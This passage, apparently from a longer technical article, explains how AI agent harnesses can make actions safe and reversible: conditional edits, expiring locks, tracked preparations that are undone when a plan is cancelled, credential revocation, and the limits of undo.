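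An agent can also word an action so that it fails if something has changed. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared ways of telling a program where to edit a file. When the text had moved by one line, edits that gave a line number corrupted 99.1% of files without reporting an error. Edits that quoted the text to replace failed cleanly when that text wasn't found. Similarly, "delete this folder if nothing in it has changed since six o'clock" is safer than "delete the largest folder".

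An agent needs a lock to keep a condition from changing while it works, and the lock should expire. Suppose the agent takes a ten-minute lock on a database table and renews it every three minutes while it exports the data. If the agent crashes, other programs can use the table again within ten minutes, whereas with a fixed four-hour lock they might have to wait nearly four hours.

A short lock can expire before the agent has finished, though. If the agent freezes for 15 minutes and then resumes, another program may have taken the lock, and both may write to the same place. A common safeguard is to give each new lock a higher number and have the storage system reject writes that carry an old number.

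### Cleaning up after a cancelled plan

Suppose the agent has moved the June exports, paused the backup and obtained a credential to prepare for an export. The principal then writes that nobody needs the export any more. These preparations no longer have a purpose, but the principal's message doesn't mention them.

It would be risky to rely on a model to remember every step it needs to undo. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, tested whether models could read the record of a finished run and list the safety-related duties the agent had left undone, such as removing a secret key or closing a session. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 49% of these duties and gave a fully correct answer in only 9% of cases. A model the researchers trained for this task found 58%. Models did worse when the duty arose early in the run, which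 is when an agent does much of its preparation. These figures come from models reviewing other agents' runs, so they don't show how often agents forget to clean up.

The harness should therefore list each preparation as the agent makes it. Each entry should record the later step the preparation serves, how to undo the preparation, and a time limit. The link to a later step works like a causal link in a planner. If the export is dropped from the plan, the harness can find every preparation that served only the export. If a payroll job also needs the backup paused, the entry lists that job too, and the backup stays paused.

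The work of undoing them could be divided like this:

| Preparation | Who undoes it | If the agent has crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on the table | The agent releases it | The database ends it when it expires |
| June exports on the second disk | The agent moves them back | The harness moves them, or gives the principal the list |
| Paused backup | The agent restarts it | The harness restarts it at a set time |
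| Credential for the export | The system that issued it revokes it | The same, or it expires |

The agent shouldn't be responsible for ending its own access. It can delete its copy of a token, but the token keeps working for anyone who has another copy until the issuing system revokes it.

Undoing everything automatically can cause new harm. If a colleague has written 12 GB into the space the agent freed, moving the June exports back might fill the disk. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* warns that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others. The agent should check the disk first and, if there isn't room, leave the files where they are and tell the principal.

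### What undo cannot do

Nobody can make a person forget a message they have read or a secret they have learned. In the study of 290 reports, 17% of the actual incidents and demonstrated attacks involved leaked secrets, and no snapshot could have undone those leaks. The owner of a leaked password or key can replace it, which makes the leaked copy useless but doesn't reverse anything someone has already done with it. A leaked customer list can't be made useless this way. YoloFS therefore asks for permission before a sensitive read.

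Making actions easy to undo might also make people careless. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that if recovery becomes easy and reliable, developers will have less reason to build good checks at the start. They present this as a hypothesis without data, based on studies of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when they feel protected. YoloFS encourages agents to run a command first and judge it by its effects. That works well for a command that only changes files, but it is dangerous if the command also sends something over the network.

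Undo could make people and agents more careless, and whether that outweighs its benefit depends mostly on the mistakes it can't fix. In an invented example, agents make 100 mistakes a year. Ninety are reversible and waste an hour each, and ten are irreversible and waste 20 hours each, for a total of 290 hours. Perfect undo would save the 90 hours lost to reversible mistakes, leaving 200. But if carelessness doubled both kinds of mistakes, the total would rise to 400. Undo reduces the total here only if mistakes increase by less than 45%.

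Bhatia and Neuman recommend that systems set their level of caution mainly by how reversible an action is. An agent could then move files freely within its own folder but would still need approval to send a message, even if everything else on the machine could be undone. Agents can also put irreversible steps last. If the export agent waits until the file is in place before telling anyone about it, it won't have to send a correction when an export is cancelled.
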